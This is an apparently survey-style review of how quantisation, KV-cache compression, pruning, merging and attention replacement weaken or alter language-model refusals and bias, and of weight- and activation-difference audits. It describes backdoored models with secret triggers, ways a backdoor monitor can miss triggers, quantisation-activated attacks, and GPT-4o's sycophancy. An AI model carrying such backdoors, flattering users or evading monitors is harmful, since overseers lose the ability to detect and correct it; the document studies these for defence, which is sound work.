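Llama-3.2-3B also refused more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak (15.2%, compared with 9.5%), but its refusals of plainly worded harmless requests hardly changed, so it hadn't become better at recognising harm. When the researcher forced its answers to the jailbreak prompts to begin with "Sure, here is", the fall in compliance disappeared, so the effect seems to depend on how the model opens its answer.

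The next step was to alter the rounding error. If W is an original weight matrix and E its rounding error, the quantised model uses W + E. Kaya built models with half the error, twice the error, and the mirror image W − E. Other versions shuffled the errors within each group of 64 weights, or replaced them with random noise of the same size. These are the changes in harmful answers or compliance, in percentage points:

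| Version | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit rounding | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Half the error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Twice the error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirror image | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Three shuffled versions | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Three random versions | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| AWQ | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| Q4_K_M | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The six shuffled and random versions average +0.4 for Qwen2.5-3B and −1.1 for Llama-3.2-3B. Errors of this size therefore don't reliably push either model in one direction. Q4_K_M had no significant overall effect on either model, but it changed the labels on 15.8% of prompts for Qwen and 11.5% for Llama.

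A linear approximation explains most of this pattern. Suppose a model has two weights, and its tendency to comply changes by 2 per unit increase in the first and by −1 per unit increase in the second. An error of (0.03, −0.02) then raises the tendency by 2 × 0.03 + (−1) × (−0.02) = 0.08. Half that error raises it by 0.04, and the opposite error, (−0.03, 0.02), lowers it by 0.08. Swapping the two original values gives (−0.02, 0.03), which is just as large an error but lowers the tendency by 0.07. With billions of weights, the effects of random errors mostly cancel out on average, but any single set of errors can still have a noticeable effect.

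The approximation isn't perfect. Neither mirror image differs significantly from the original model, though both differ clearly from the real 4-bit build. In Llama-3.2-3B, all three shuffled versions reduced compliance, on average by almost half as much as the real error did, so the exact arrangement of the errors may not explain the whole effect.

It is also unclear whether real rounding is more harmful than random noise. If the real error were just another random pattern, it would have a one-in-seven chance of causing the largest of the seven changes. It caused the largest change in both models, but Kaya ran the full set of controls only where the 4-bit model had already changed, which makes this result much less surprising. The experiment gives good evidence that the direction of a change depends on the particular error, but it doesn't show that rounding itself tends to weaken refusals.

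### Why audits of quantised models disagree

Rounding error depends on the combination of model and rounding method, and models differ in how sensitive they are to it, so two audits can reach opposite conclusions without either being mistaken. Kaya's AWQ build of Llama-3.2-3B complied with jailbreak prompts about as often as the original, but the refusal rate of Kadadekar's AWQ build of the same model fell by 22.7 points. The two builds were made with different software and tested on different prompts, so these results don't establish whether AWQ is safe for this model.

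Averages over several models can hide changes in individual models. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) tested how often very small models refuse 250 harmless requests. The average refusal rate was 18.6% at 16 bits and 19.1% at 4 bits. But from 16 to 4 bits, the rate rose by 22.4 percentage points in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 5.2 in Llama-3.2-1B, and fell by 15.2 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 7.2 in SmolLM2-360M. All four changes were statistically significant, but none of the changes at 8 bits were.

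Three small models can't show how common such changes are, or whether they occur in models with hundreds of billions of parameters. Kaya always took the most probable token, whereas deployed models usually sample, and a single judge, itself a 4-bit model, produced most of the labels. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute a general claim, such as that a 4-bit model refuses the same requests as the original if it predicts text about as well. The only safe way to check a given build is to run a paired test against the original model. This matters even more when the file comes from an unknown source, because an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well until it is quantised.

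### Can anything cheaper than a refusal test predict the loss?

Neither bit width nor perplexity seems to be a reliable guide to how quantisation changes behaviour. With half the rounding error, Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.005 nats per token worse than the original at predicting text, but its compliance with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points. MXFP4, a 4-bit floating-point format, worsened text prediction most in all three of Kaya's models but didn't change Qwen2.5-3B's behaviour after a forced start. Kadadekar compared 36 pairs of quality and safety measures, and every pair was positively correlated for some models and negatively correlated for others.

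A tester with access to the weights might check the refusal direction instead, but this can miss a loss of refusals. In Kadadekar's study, the direction in every AWQ and GPTQ build had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with the original, including the builds that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far the model's activations moved along the direction, which can happen even when the direction itself stays the same. Rounding moved both affected models as expected, Qwen2.5-3B away from refusal and Llama-3.2-3B towards it. But several other versions of Qwen2.5-3B moved almost as far without becoming more compliant, and the Llama version with twice the error moved the wrong way even though its behaviour changed most.

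Kadadekar tried three more internal measures on the AWQ and GPTQ builds. The model's uncertainty about its first token and the calibration of its confidence hardly differed between dangerous and harmless builds. Neurons that respond differently to harmful and harmless requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as other neurons, but this was equally true of builds that still refused. With only eleven quantised builds, Kadadekar could have missed a moderately useful measure, but not one good enough to replace a refusal test.

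Changes in the wording of refusals worked better. Models that had lost refusals tended to make their remaining ones longer, with more varied openings. Kadadekar combined four such features into a score that flagged all ten builds of concern (the nine above and a borderline one) and cleared 23 of the 45 quantised builds. The weights and thresholds came from these same builds, so the score may do worse on others. It also requires running harmful requests through both models, which is most of the work of testing refusals directly.

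### Rounding the attention cache

Compressing a model's key-value (KV) cache can also change its behaviour, even when the weights are intact. During generation, the cache stores two vectors per attention layer for every earlier token, a key and a value, so that the model doesn't have to recompute them. The keys determine how much attention each token gets, and the values contain the information the layer takes from that token. For Llama-3.1-8B at 16 bits, the cache takes up about 13 gigabytes for a text of 100,000 tokens, nearly as much as the weights, so operators often store it with fewer bits.

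Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, measured how many of a model's refusals turned into compliance when they rounded its cache. These are some of their results on a set of 520 harmful requests:

| Bits per cached number | Model | Refusals that became compliance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% |
| 4 | Mistral-7B | 15.2% |
| 4 | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.8% |
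| 3 | DeepSeek-7B | 51.6% |
| 3 | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.7% |
| 3 | Gemma-2-9B | 0.8% |
| 2 | Gemma-2-9B | 91.8% |
| 2 | Llama-3.1-8B | 58.1% |

Refusals drop suddenly, at a different precision in each model. This measure ignores prompts that the original model answered and the quantised one refuses, so part of a small figure could be ordinary variation in both directions. The largest figures may partly reflect general damage to the model. Qwen2.5-7B's perplexity had already risen 1,803-fold at 6 bits, so some of its apparent compliance at 4 bits may be broken text that isn't a refusal. At 2 bits, Yi-1.5-9B stopped refusing 54.9% of the unsafe requests it had refused before, but it also refused 85.2% of safe ones, up from 2.0%, so it had lost much of its ability to tell the two apart. Mistral-7B is more worrying because its perplexity rose by only 3%, and an operator who checked only perplexity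 would have missed the lost refusals.

Quantising to 8 bits sometimes reduced refusals too. Qwen2.5-7B lost 0.2% of its refusals with evenly spaced 8-bit values. In vLLM, a widely used serving program, it lost 7.1% with one 8-bit floating-point format and 30.3% with another. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves fewer for precision.

Xu and colleagues attribute much of the damage to a few channels (positions in the vector) with very large values. Suppose a key vector ranges from −30 to 30. Four bits allow 16 evenly spaced values, which are 4 apart, and the two nearest zero are −2 and 2. A channel that varies only between −1 and 1 therefore keeps only its sign. If the model uses such a channel to recognise harmful requests, it loses most of that information, while perplexity may hardly change. In eight of nine models, rounding the keys alone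 caused at least 76% of the damage.

If this is right, using a separate scale for each set of 64 channels should help. This reduced the loss from about 92% to 2.7% in Gemma-2-9B at 2 bits, but only from 15.2% to 7.3% in Mistral-7B at 4 bits, and it barely helped Qwen2.5-7B. Keeping the first two layers of the Qwen model's cache at 16 bits reduced its loss to 1.9%. To choose between such remedies, the researchers propose a test on 20 to 50 prompts that measures how much finer scales help in the most sensitive layer. They report that it predicted the right kind of remedy for all nine main models. But Qwen2.5-7B and Yi-1.5-9B received different recommendations despite similar scores (54.5% and 50.0%), so the score doesn't determine the choice by itself.

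### Removing individual weights

Pruning methods differ mainly in how they decide what a model can do without. Magnitude pruning sets the smallest weights to zero. Activation-aware pruning also considers the inputs that each weight multiplies. The best-known version, Wanda, runs some sample text through the model and scores each weight as:

importance = |weight| × size of its inputs on the sample text

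Magnitude pruning would remove a weight of 0.1 before a weight of 0.5 because it is smaller. Wanda multiplies each weight's magnitude by the size of its inputs and removes the lowest scores first. If the 0.1 weight has inputs of size 10 and the 0.5 weight has inputs of size 1, their scores are 1.0 and 0.5, so Wanda would remove the 0.5 weight first.

Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias*, compared both methods with random pruning in three chat models. They used 12,148 questions that don't contain enough information for an answer. A question might mention a young person and an old person and ask which of them is bad with computers. The right answer is that one can't tell, and a model that guessed among the three options would give the stereotyped one 33.3% of the time. The results for Wanda were:

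| Model | Measure | Unpruned | 50% of weights removed | 70% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Stereotyped answers | 28.2% | 51.9% | 40.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Perplexity | 4.37 | 4.52 | 7.12 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Stereotyped answers | 6.5% | 6.5% | 33.2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Perplexity | 8.94 | 13.10 | 67.71 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Stereotyped answers | 14.9% | 14.4% | 38.1% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | Perplexity | 4.44 | 5.66 | 19.40 |

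Randomly pruning half the weights made the models unusable. Their perplexity rose to between about 98,000 and 48 million, and they gave stereotyped answers about as often as guessing would. Magnitude pruning of half the weights left Gemma's bias almost unchanged, raised Mistral's to about 41%, and brought Phi's to roughly the level of guessing.

The researchers describe a "Smart Pruning Paradox", in which Wanda preserves language best but amplifies bias most. At 50% sparsity, only Mistral-7B fits this description. Its perplexity rose by only 3.5%, while stereotyped answers became far more common than guessing would explain. In the other two models, Wanda hardly changed the bias at 50%, and it did less harm to Phi than magnitude pruning did. At 70%, the perplexity of those two models rose so much that any quality check would have caught the damage.

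Rath and Maliakkal also report that at 70%, between 47% and 59% of the questions that had never received a stereotyped answer received one at least once in five attempts. Guessing would have a similar effect. A model that guessed afresh each time would give at least one stereotyped answer to 1 − (2/3)⁵, or 87%, of questions, and one that repeated its first guess would do so for 33%. The models had probably lost much of their ability to recognise that a question has no answer, which matters even if they acquired no new prejudice.

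Setting scattered weights to zero saved neither storage nor time in these tests. Mistral-7B took up 14.5 gigabytes before and after pruning, because standard file formats store a zero like any other number. Saving either usually requires special hardware or removing whole parts of the model.

### Removing whole layers

A developer can delete an attention layer to reduce storage and computation, and can leave the rest of the model in place because the layer only adds to the vectors that pass through it. *Don't Go Breaking My LLM* (2026) removed up to 12 attention layers from Llama-2 and examined the words that a standard explanation method identifies as important for the model's answer. In a test on film-review sentiment, deleting those words changed the original model's confidence by 0.108 on average. The change rose to 0.233 with four layers removed and fell to −0.012 with twelve, so the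 explanation no longer identified words that supported the answer. These changes didn't necessarily match the losses of accuracy. The results concern explanations and don't show how removing layers affects refusals or bias.

Some evidence on refusals comes from other kinds of pruning. *Alignment-Constrained Dynamic Pruning for LLMs* (2025) pruned Llama-2-7B-Chat at a ratio of 30%. With an existing pruning method, the model failed to refuse 35.3% of the requests it should have refused. A variant that preserves the circuits involved in refusing reduced this to 21.6%.

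Pruning can also target unsafe behaviour. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026), removing weights associated with unsafe answers raised a model's refusal rate on one dataset from 55.7% to 93.2%. In *The Privacy and Security Risks of Edge LLM Optimization*, a review of ways to fit models onto small devices, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) also stress that compression can weaken or strengthen a safety property. However, an apparent improvement may just reflect lost ability. In *Safety-Potential Pruning for Enhancing Safety Prompts Against VLM Jailbreaking Without Retraining* (2026), a study of models that accept images, removing half the weights without targeting unsafe behaviour also improved the safety score, but the models became much less useful.

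## What happens when models are merged or their attention layers are replaced?

When developers merge several models or convert a model's attention layers, they usually aim to keep the original models' abilities, and they mostly check this with capability tests.

### Adding up fine-tunes

A task vector is a fine-tuned model's weights minus the weights of its starting model. Many merging methods add a weighted sum of these vectors to the starting model:

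merged weights = starting weights + λ₁ × task vector 1 + λ₂ × task vector 2

Suppose the starting model has two weights, (1.0, 0.5). One fine-tune changes them to (1.4, 0.8) and another to (1.2, 0.2), so the task vectors are (0.4, 0.3) and (0.2, −0.3). With both coefficients at 0.5, the merged model has weights (1.3, 0.5). The changes to the second weight cancel, so the merged model loses whatever either fine-tune had learned through that weight.

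Averaging works only because the models are closely related. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that a network computes the same function if its neurons are reordered. Two networks trained separately may therefore have similar neurons in different positions, and averaging would mix unrelated ones. Models fine-tuned from the same starting model keep its neuron order and stay close together. Under some smoothness assumptions, the averaged model's loss can exceed the mean of the two models' losses by at most an amount proportional to the squared distance between the models. As with quantisation, a small change in loss is weak evidence of how refusals have changed.

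### Can safe models merge into an unsafe one?

*Alignment-Preserving Large Language Model Merging via Fisher-Guided Geometric Constraints* (Roy, Patel and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Hammoud and colleagues in which popular merging methods produced highly misaligned models, with little change in perplexity or task scores. In describing this result, Roy and colleagues say both that a merged model can be unsafe even when every component is safe and that a single misaligned component can dominate the merge ("one bad model spoils the bunch"). The second claim is much less surprising, and evidence for it doesn't establish the first.

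Merging two models that both refuse a request could still produce one that complies. Suppose a model refuses whenever some internal score is above zero, and the starting model's score is 1.0. Two fine-tunes each lower it by 0.6, so both models still refuse, with a score of 0.4. Adding both task vectors in full to the starting model lowers the score by 1.2, to −0.2, and the merged model complies. Averaging the vectors instead would leave the score at 0.4. Real networks aren't this linear, so averaging isn't guaranteed to be safe either, but merges that add several task vectors at full strength are especially suspect.

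### Between a base model and its chat version

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, merged pretrained models with their instruction-tuned versions to undo the overconfidence that post-training causes. An equal mixture of the two Gemma-3-12B models roughly halved the gap between confidence and accuracy on a difficult knowledge test and scored 44.1%, higher than either original model (42.4% and 39.8%).

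They also measured safety at each step between the two parents. ToxiGen is a test of toxicity, on which higher scores are safer here. WMDP tests hazardous knowledge, so lower scores are safer. The table adds Gemma's score for following instructions:

| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma: instructions | Gemma: ToxiGen | Gemma: WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B: ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B: WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
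| 0 (pretrained) | 19.4 | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 47.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 55.5 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 76.2 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (instruction-tuned) | 77.1 | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Merging a model with its pretrained version barely changes its hazardous knowledge, but its safety score on ToxiGen falls abruptly. With just 10% of the pretrained model mixed in, Gemma lost about two thirds of the safety it had gained on ToxiGen, and Qwen lost all of it. Gemma still followed instructions almost as well as before, so a developer who checked only that would have missed the loss of safety.

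Hu and colleagues argue that no merge is less safe than the pretrained model, which anyone can already download. But every Qwen merge scored one to three points below the pretrained model on ToxiGen, although differences this small may be noise. Someone who would otherwise deploy the instruction-tuned model also needs a comparison with that model instead. The ToxiGen scores need some caution because Gemma's score stays between 43.2 and 43.3 from the pretrained model to the equal mixture, and these models may have given much the same answer to every item. Neither test measures refusals.

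### Merging with safety as a constraint

Safety-aware merging methods use a model known to behave well as a reference. Roy and colleagues describe SafeMerge, which compares a fine-tuned model's changes with those of a safety-trained model, layer by layer, and reverts the layers where the changes point in clearly different directions. The method reduced harmful answers in Llama-2 and Qwen models with negligible loss of usefulness.

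AlignMerge chooses the merged weights by minimising the sum of three penalties. The first penalises distance from the specialised models. The second penalises movement away from the safe starting model in directions to which its safe behaviour is sensitive. In the paper's two-weight illustration, this second penalty is 9 × (first change)² + (second change)², so moving the sensitive first weight by 0.1 adds 0.09 and moving the second by the same amount adds 0.01. The third applies when an alignment score falls below a chosen minimum.

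Across five model families, Roy and colleagues report that their merging method produced lower toxicity and better alignment ratings from an LLM judge than earlier methods. The merged models matched or exceeded the best specialised model at following instructions, reasoning and helpfulness. They also report a better alignment score, but this is weaker evidence because the method optimises that score directly. The score measures how cleanly a model's activations separate safe prompts from unsafe ones. A model can separate the two and still comply with unsafe prompts, as the fine-tuned audio models described earlier did.

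### Why replace attention?

With ordinary attention, the computation per token and the key-value cache both grow with the length of the text. Linear attention replaces the cache with a state of fixed size. For each token, the layer still computes a key k, a value v and a query q, but it adds the key and value to a running table S and then reads from it:

S_new = S_old + v kᵀ

output = S_new q

Suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one. Storing the value 5 under the key (1, 0) and the value 3 under (0, 1) gives the state S = (5, 3), and the query (1, 0) correctly returns 5. Storing 10 under a third key, (0.6, 0.8), changes the state to (11, 11), and the same query now returns 11. With only two dimensions, the third key has to overlap with the others, so the stored values interfere.

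Gated DeltaNet, a widely used variant, removes whatever the state already returns for a new key before it writes the new value. In the example, the third key then returns exactly 10, and the first returns 7.76. The layer can also let old contents fade. Some interference remains because the state has a limited capacity. With keys and values of 128 numbers each, it contains only as many numbers as the cache for 64 tokens.

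Developers therefore usually build hybrids, which keep ordinary attention in some layers. In *On-Policy Attention Linearization*, Raje, Nayak and colleagues (2026) kept a quarter of the attention layers in two models. At 128,000 tokens, this cut the memory needed for the cache and states to about a quarter, and under heavy load the models produced text about twice as fast.

### The usual recipe

Most conversions follow much the same steps. HALO, the method of Chen, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right*, is typical:

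1. Copy the old attention layer's weights into the new layer wherever they fit.
2. Train each new layer separately to give the same output as the old layer for the same input, by minimising the squared difference.
3. Assemble the hybrid and train it to match the original model's next-token probabilities, by minimising KL(original from hybrid).
4. Fine-tune the hybrid on longer texts.

HALO needs 2.3 billion tokens, less than 0.01% of what the original Qwen3 models were pretrained on. Earlier methods for making hybrids used between 7 billion and 400 billion.

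The new layers have gates that control how quickly the state fades and how strongly each token is written into it. The old layers have no counterpart to these gates, so copying weights isn't enough. *Taylor-Calibrate* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets the gates from measurements of the old layer. For example, if an attention head looked back 100 tokens on average, its replacement starts with a state that loses half its contents in about 100 tokens. After this and a short round of layer matching, the converted models reached the same quality using a fifth to a ninth of the training tokens.

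### Retrieval suffers most

Linear attention is worst at retrieving a specific detail from a long text. In *Distilling to Hybrid Attention Models via KL-Guided Layer Selection*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) kept different numbers of attention layers in two three-billion-parameter models. Retrieval improved steadily with each added layer. Scores on short commonsense questions hardly changed, and were close to the original models' even with one attention layer. In another experiment, a model whose attention reached back only 16 tokens still did well on commonsense questions, so such tests reveal very little about what a conversion has damaged.

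It also matters which layers remain. Li and colleagues first convert every layer, then restore one at a time, retrain briefly, and measure how much closer the model gets to the original. HALO instead replaces one layer at a time and keeps those whose loss hurts retrieval most relative to commonsense. Chen and colleagues compared several choices for Qwen3-1.7B using their own training recipe. The retrieval scores are for finding a planted sentence in a long text:

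| Attention layers kept | Commonsense | Retrieval, 32,000 tokens | Retrieval, 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (original model) | 58.5 | 99.9 | 38.6 |
| A quarter, HALO's choice | 55.9 | 94.1 | 79.9 |
| A quarter, Li and colleagues' method | 55.3 | 72.8 | 58.3 |
| A quarter, evenly spaced | 54.0 | 68.2 | 61.9 |
| A quarter, all in the second half | 55.8 | 50.5 | 39.2 |
| None | 56.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 |

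The hybrids do better than the original at 128,000 tokens partly because HALO also changes how the model encodes positions.

Simple retrieval tests can overstate a hybrid model's retrieval ability. When Raje and colleagues tested HALO's conversion of Qwen3-4B, the hybrid found a single planted item about 90% of the time, but only 28–37% of the time when the text contained several similar items. The original model was nearly perfect on both tests.

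OPAL adds a long stage of on-policy distillation, in which the hybrid trains on text it wrote itself, with the original model as the teacher. OPAL's developers argue that ordinary distillation never shows a hybrid how to recover from its own mistakes, which alter its state and so affect everything it writes afterwards. OPAL's version of Qwen3-4B retrieved information as well as the original at lengths up to 32,000 tokens, even though its attention layers were evenly spaced. The choice of layers may therefore matter less when the training is better.

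### Good perplexity, broken answers

A model whose attention layers have been replaced can predict text well but fail to apply its knowledge. In *Stuck on "A"*, Bao (2026) replaced 21 of the 28 attention layers in Qwen3-0.6B-Base. After distillation, the hybrid's loss was only 0.128 nats per token higher than the original's, but it scored 28.8% on a Chinese multiple-choice exam, compared with 50.6% for the original and 25% for guessing.

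To find out why, Bao gave the hybrid 161 other questions, each with its four options in four different orders. A model that can identify the correct option should change its letter when that option moves. The hybrid chose "A" 81% of the time, and on 106 questions it gave the same letter in all four orders. Another 1,000 training steps, mostly on questions in this format, raised the exam score to 41.3% and reduced the number of such questions from 106 to 47.

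The quick repair suggests that much of the knowledge had survived but the hybrid could no longer connect it to the answer letters. Bao had no test that avoided letters, so could not rule out that some knowledge was also lost. Multiple-choice safety tests of converted models could be misleading for the same reason, since a low score might only show a preference for "A".

### Does post-training survive conversion?

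HALO distills a model into a hybrid by training on educational web pages, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge may weaken the instruction-following and alignment that the original model learned in post-training. They say all existing methods for distilling models into hybrids share this shortcoming. Li and colleagues also started from instruction-tuned models and distilled them on general web text.

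Training the hybrid to match the original's probabilities on such text barely penalises the loss of refusals. Suppose one token in 10,000 belongs to a reply to a harmful request. If the hybrid lost its refusals and diverged from the original by 3 nats on each of those tokens, the average divergence would rise by only 0.0003 nats. By comparison, the average divergence in Bao's hybrid was 0.160 nats after distillation.

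Mathematics scores provide some indirect evidence, because post-training usually raises them a great deal. In tests by Raje and colleagues, HALO's version of Qwen3-4B averaged 6.4% on a set of mathematics benchmarks, compared with 58.5% for the original. OPAL preserved much more, with 67.6% against 81.1% for the same model in its thinking mode. After training on 400 million tokens of its own answers, the hybrid solved 33.3% of the problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 17.5% for a control trained on the original model's answers.

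No known study directly measures refusal or honesty before and after a conversion, whether the recipe is on-policy or not. OPAL's tests cover commonsense, retrieval and mathematics. Its on-policy prompts are mathematics problems, everyday instructions and retrieval tasks, so the hybrid would rarely have practised refusing. Bao reports that "persona alignment" survives conversion, but the persona was trained into the model after its layers had been replaced, so the result shows only that a hybrid can learn a new persona. Bao also reports that the final model's refusals are unstable when its answers are sampled, but gives no rate.

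Research on where refusal is located doesn't settle whether it survives when attention layers are replaced. *Localizing Safety Alignment* (2026) places refusal mainly in the MLPs and the middle of the network. Conversion keeps the original MLPs, though the later training steps often change them. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) implies that safety normally depends on a small number of attention heads, which a conversion could easily remove. EMERGE's near-zero result for a hybrid model doesn't answer the question either, because it concerns the effect of later fine-tuning.

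Researchers could test directly whether conversion weakens refusals by giving a chat model the same harmful and harmless requests before and after conversion. As a control, they would need to give the unconverted model the same final fine-tuning on long texts, since that fine-tuning alone might weaken refusals.

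## What can be read from differences in weights, activations and logits?

OpenAI missed GPT-4o's sycophancy partly because no evaluation in its release process measured it. The methods in this section don't require anyone to guess the behaviour in advance. Researchers subtract the starting model's weights, activations or logits from the modified model's and look for a pattern in the difference. For weights and activations, the two models must have the same architecture, and for logits they must share a token vocabulary. The methods therefore suit fine-tuned models best, and nearly all the evidence about them comes from fine-tuning.

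### Using the weight difference as a monitor

Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model can often get the starting model's weights too, but not the training data. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, use the two sets of weights to spot unusual inputs while the fine-tuned model is running:

1. In each layer, take the last matrix of the attention part and the last matrix of the MLP, which produce the vectors that the layer adds to the activations. Subtract the starting model's version of each from the fine-tuned one.
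2. Find the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, its top singular vectors. This gives 40 directions per layer.
3. Run ordinary conversations through the model. For each direction, record the lowest and highest cosine similarity with any token's activation.
4. Flag any later input that falls outside one of these ranges, then widen the range to include it.

The strongest directions show what fine-tuning added most to a layer's output, so an input that triggers a newly learned behaviour should match one of them unusually well. After n − 1 ordinary inputs, the next one has about a 1/n chance of setting a new high for a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new low. With t directions, the chance that it sets a new high or low on any of them, and so raises a false alarm, is at most about 2t/n. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so guaranteeing a false-alarm rate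 of 1% would take 256,000 ordinary inputs. The bound assumes that the mix of ordinary inputs stays the same.

Zhong and Raghunathan tested the monitor on models with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger in the prompt switches on. In this case, the behaviour was complying with harmful requests. In eight of nine set-ups, the monitor flagged between 93% and 100% of the triggered conversations and fewer than 1% of ordinary ones. In the ninth it flagged 66.7% of triggered conversations, which the paper's summary of "93% to 100%" leaves out. The researchers attribute the lower rate to the trigger words in that set-up, which included "2024" and "OpenAI" and were common in the ordinary conversations. Detection was much better with other trigger words.

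They also tested the monitor on models that developers had trained to forget a subject, treating questions about that subject as the unusual inputs. The monitor flagged 91% of conversations about Harry Potter in one model and 95% of those about harmful content in another. In a third, which had "unlearned" hazardous biology and hacking, it flagged only 36%.

The monitor can detect a backdoor only when its trigger appears in the traffic. If the trigger also appears in the conversations used to set the ranges, it counts as normal. Because the ranges widen after each alarm, a second use of the same trigger may also go undetected.

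The same directions can help an auditor who isn't looking for a particular behaviour. Zhong and Raghunathan ran a million conversations through the chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and had GPT-5.1 summarise the ten highest-scoring and ten lowest-scoring conversations for each direction. For Qwen, 26 of the summaries mentioned emoji, compared with one for OLMo and two for Llama. In a direct test on 50 prompts suited to emoji, Qwen also used them most often, in 50% of its answers, compared with 26% for OLMo and 6% for Llama.

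However, the number of directions related to a topic is a poor measure of how common that topic was in the training data. Political content made up 1.7–3.7% of the OLMo fine-tuning data that the researchers sampled, but no direction's summary mentioned it. Prompts for the image generator Midjourney made up only about 0.1% and accounted for three directions. The researchers suggest that data can be present without changing behaviour much, and recommend confirming every finding with a behavioural test.

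### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

With the monitor, someone still has to work out what each direction means. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train models to describe the difference. They make thousands of fine-tuned versions of one starting model, each with a known change, and train a single LoRA adapter that, when added to any of these versions, makes it correctly answer a question such as "What topic were you trained on?" If this works, the adapter should also make a new fine-tuned model describe a change that nobody has labelled.

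In the main experiment, each of 4,760 fine-tuned versions brought up a particular topic only if the prompt began with a secret code. The researchers trained the adapter on 4,660 versions and tested it on the other 100, with a judge scoring the answers on a five-point scale. For Qwen3-4B, the average score was 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 when the fine-tuned model was asked directly without it. Having another model guess the topic from the fine-tuned model's answers to twenty ordinary questions scored 1.38. This method worked about as well as the adapter only when the tester put the secret code before each question.

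In a second experiment, the researchers trained each version on 100 news stories about one invented event, and the adapter had to produce the headline. For Qwen3-4B, the adapter averaged 4.22, compared with 1.00 for asking the model directly.

The adapters don't transfer from one kind of change to another. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models, hardly better than no adapter. Goel and colleagues blame the small, uniform training sets and expect larger, more varied ones to help. For now, a developer has to produce thousands of examples of the kind of change they expect to find, and a developer who knows what to expect could often write a behavioural test instead.

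The adapters could not identify triggers, even within one kind of change. When trained to report the three-digit code instead of the topic, they got none of 100 right in any of five models, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues speculate that this is because a model can report a behaviour by producing some of it, but to report a trigger it would have to work backwards from whatever mechanism recognises the trigger. They compare this to a program that prints "yes" only for a certain password and stores the password in scrambled form. Anyone who reads the program can see that it might print "yes", but not what to type.

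### Reading the activation difference

The Activation Difference Lens (ADL), from *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, needs no labelled examples. It requires access to both models' activations and some text that has nothing to do with the fine-tuning:

1. Run 10,000 passages of general text through both models. Record the middle layer's activations at each of the first five tokens.
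2. At each position, average over the passages and subtract the starting model's average from the fine-tuned model's.
3. Convert the resulting vector into tokens. One way is the logit lens, as in the earlier study of refusals. Another is Patchscope, which inserts the vector into a prompt made of repeated words and records which word the model would repeat next.
4. Add the vector to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers everyday requests, at the greatest strength that still gives coherent text.

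The passages cover many subjects, so effects specific to one passage mostly average out, leaving a constant shift that fine-tuning adds whatever text the model processes. In a Qwen model that had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers, Patchscope produced tokens such as "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered this model with the vector and asked it for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began to describe a cosy coffee for cat lovers.

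The researchers tested ADL on 33 model organisms with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They had trained twenty of these on synthetic documents that state false facts, for example about how to bake a cake. The rest were examples of emergent misalignment, subliminal learning and a game in which the model hides a secret word. To measure how useful the clues were, they gave them to an agent based on GPT-5, which had to describe what the fine-tuning had been for. Other agents got ordinary answers from the models instead of the clues. Each agent could also send a limited number of prompts to both models. A grader then scored the descriptions from 1 to 5:

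| Clues from ADL | Prompts allowed | Organisms scoring at least 2 (broad purpose) | Organisms scoring at least 4 (specific details) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The clues clearly helped more than a long conversation with the model. They usually revealed the subject of the training, but much less often what the model had learned about it. An agent might report that a model had been trained on technical cookery without finding the false claims about oven temperatures. A tester who knows the subject can at least ask better questions, which is probably why results were better with five prompts than with none.

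### Are narrowly trained organisms too easy to detect?

The researchers also conclude, less encouragingly, that such organisms are poor stand-ins for ordinary fine-tuning. ADL could read little or no trace of ordinary chat training. The traces of narrow training were so strong that ADL could still read them when the researchers compared the organism with the pretrained model, a difference that also includes all of the chat training.

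They suspect a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, the model can lower its loss by representing "cake" all the time. To test this, they took the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lay along the difference vector and replaced it with the same part of the starting model's activations. The loss on the training documents rose in all three models they tried. On general text, the loss fell in a Qwen and a Llama model, as expected if the shift is useless outside the training data. It rose slightly in Gemma 3 1B, but replacing other directions had a similar effect there.

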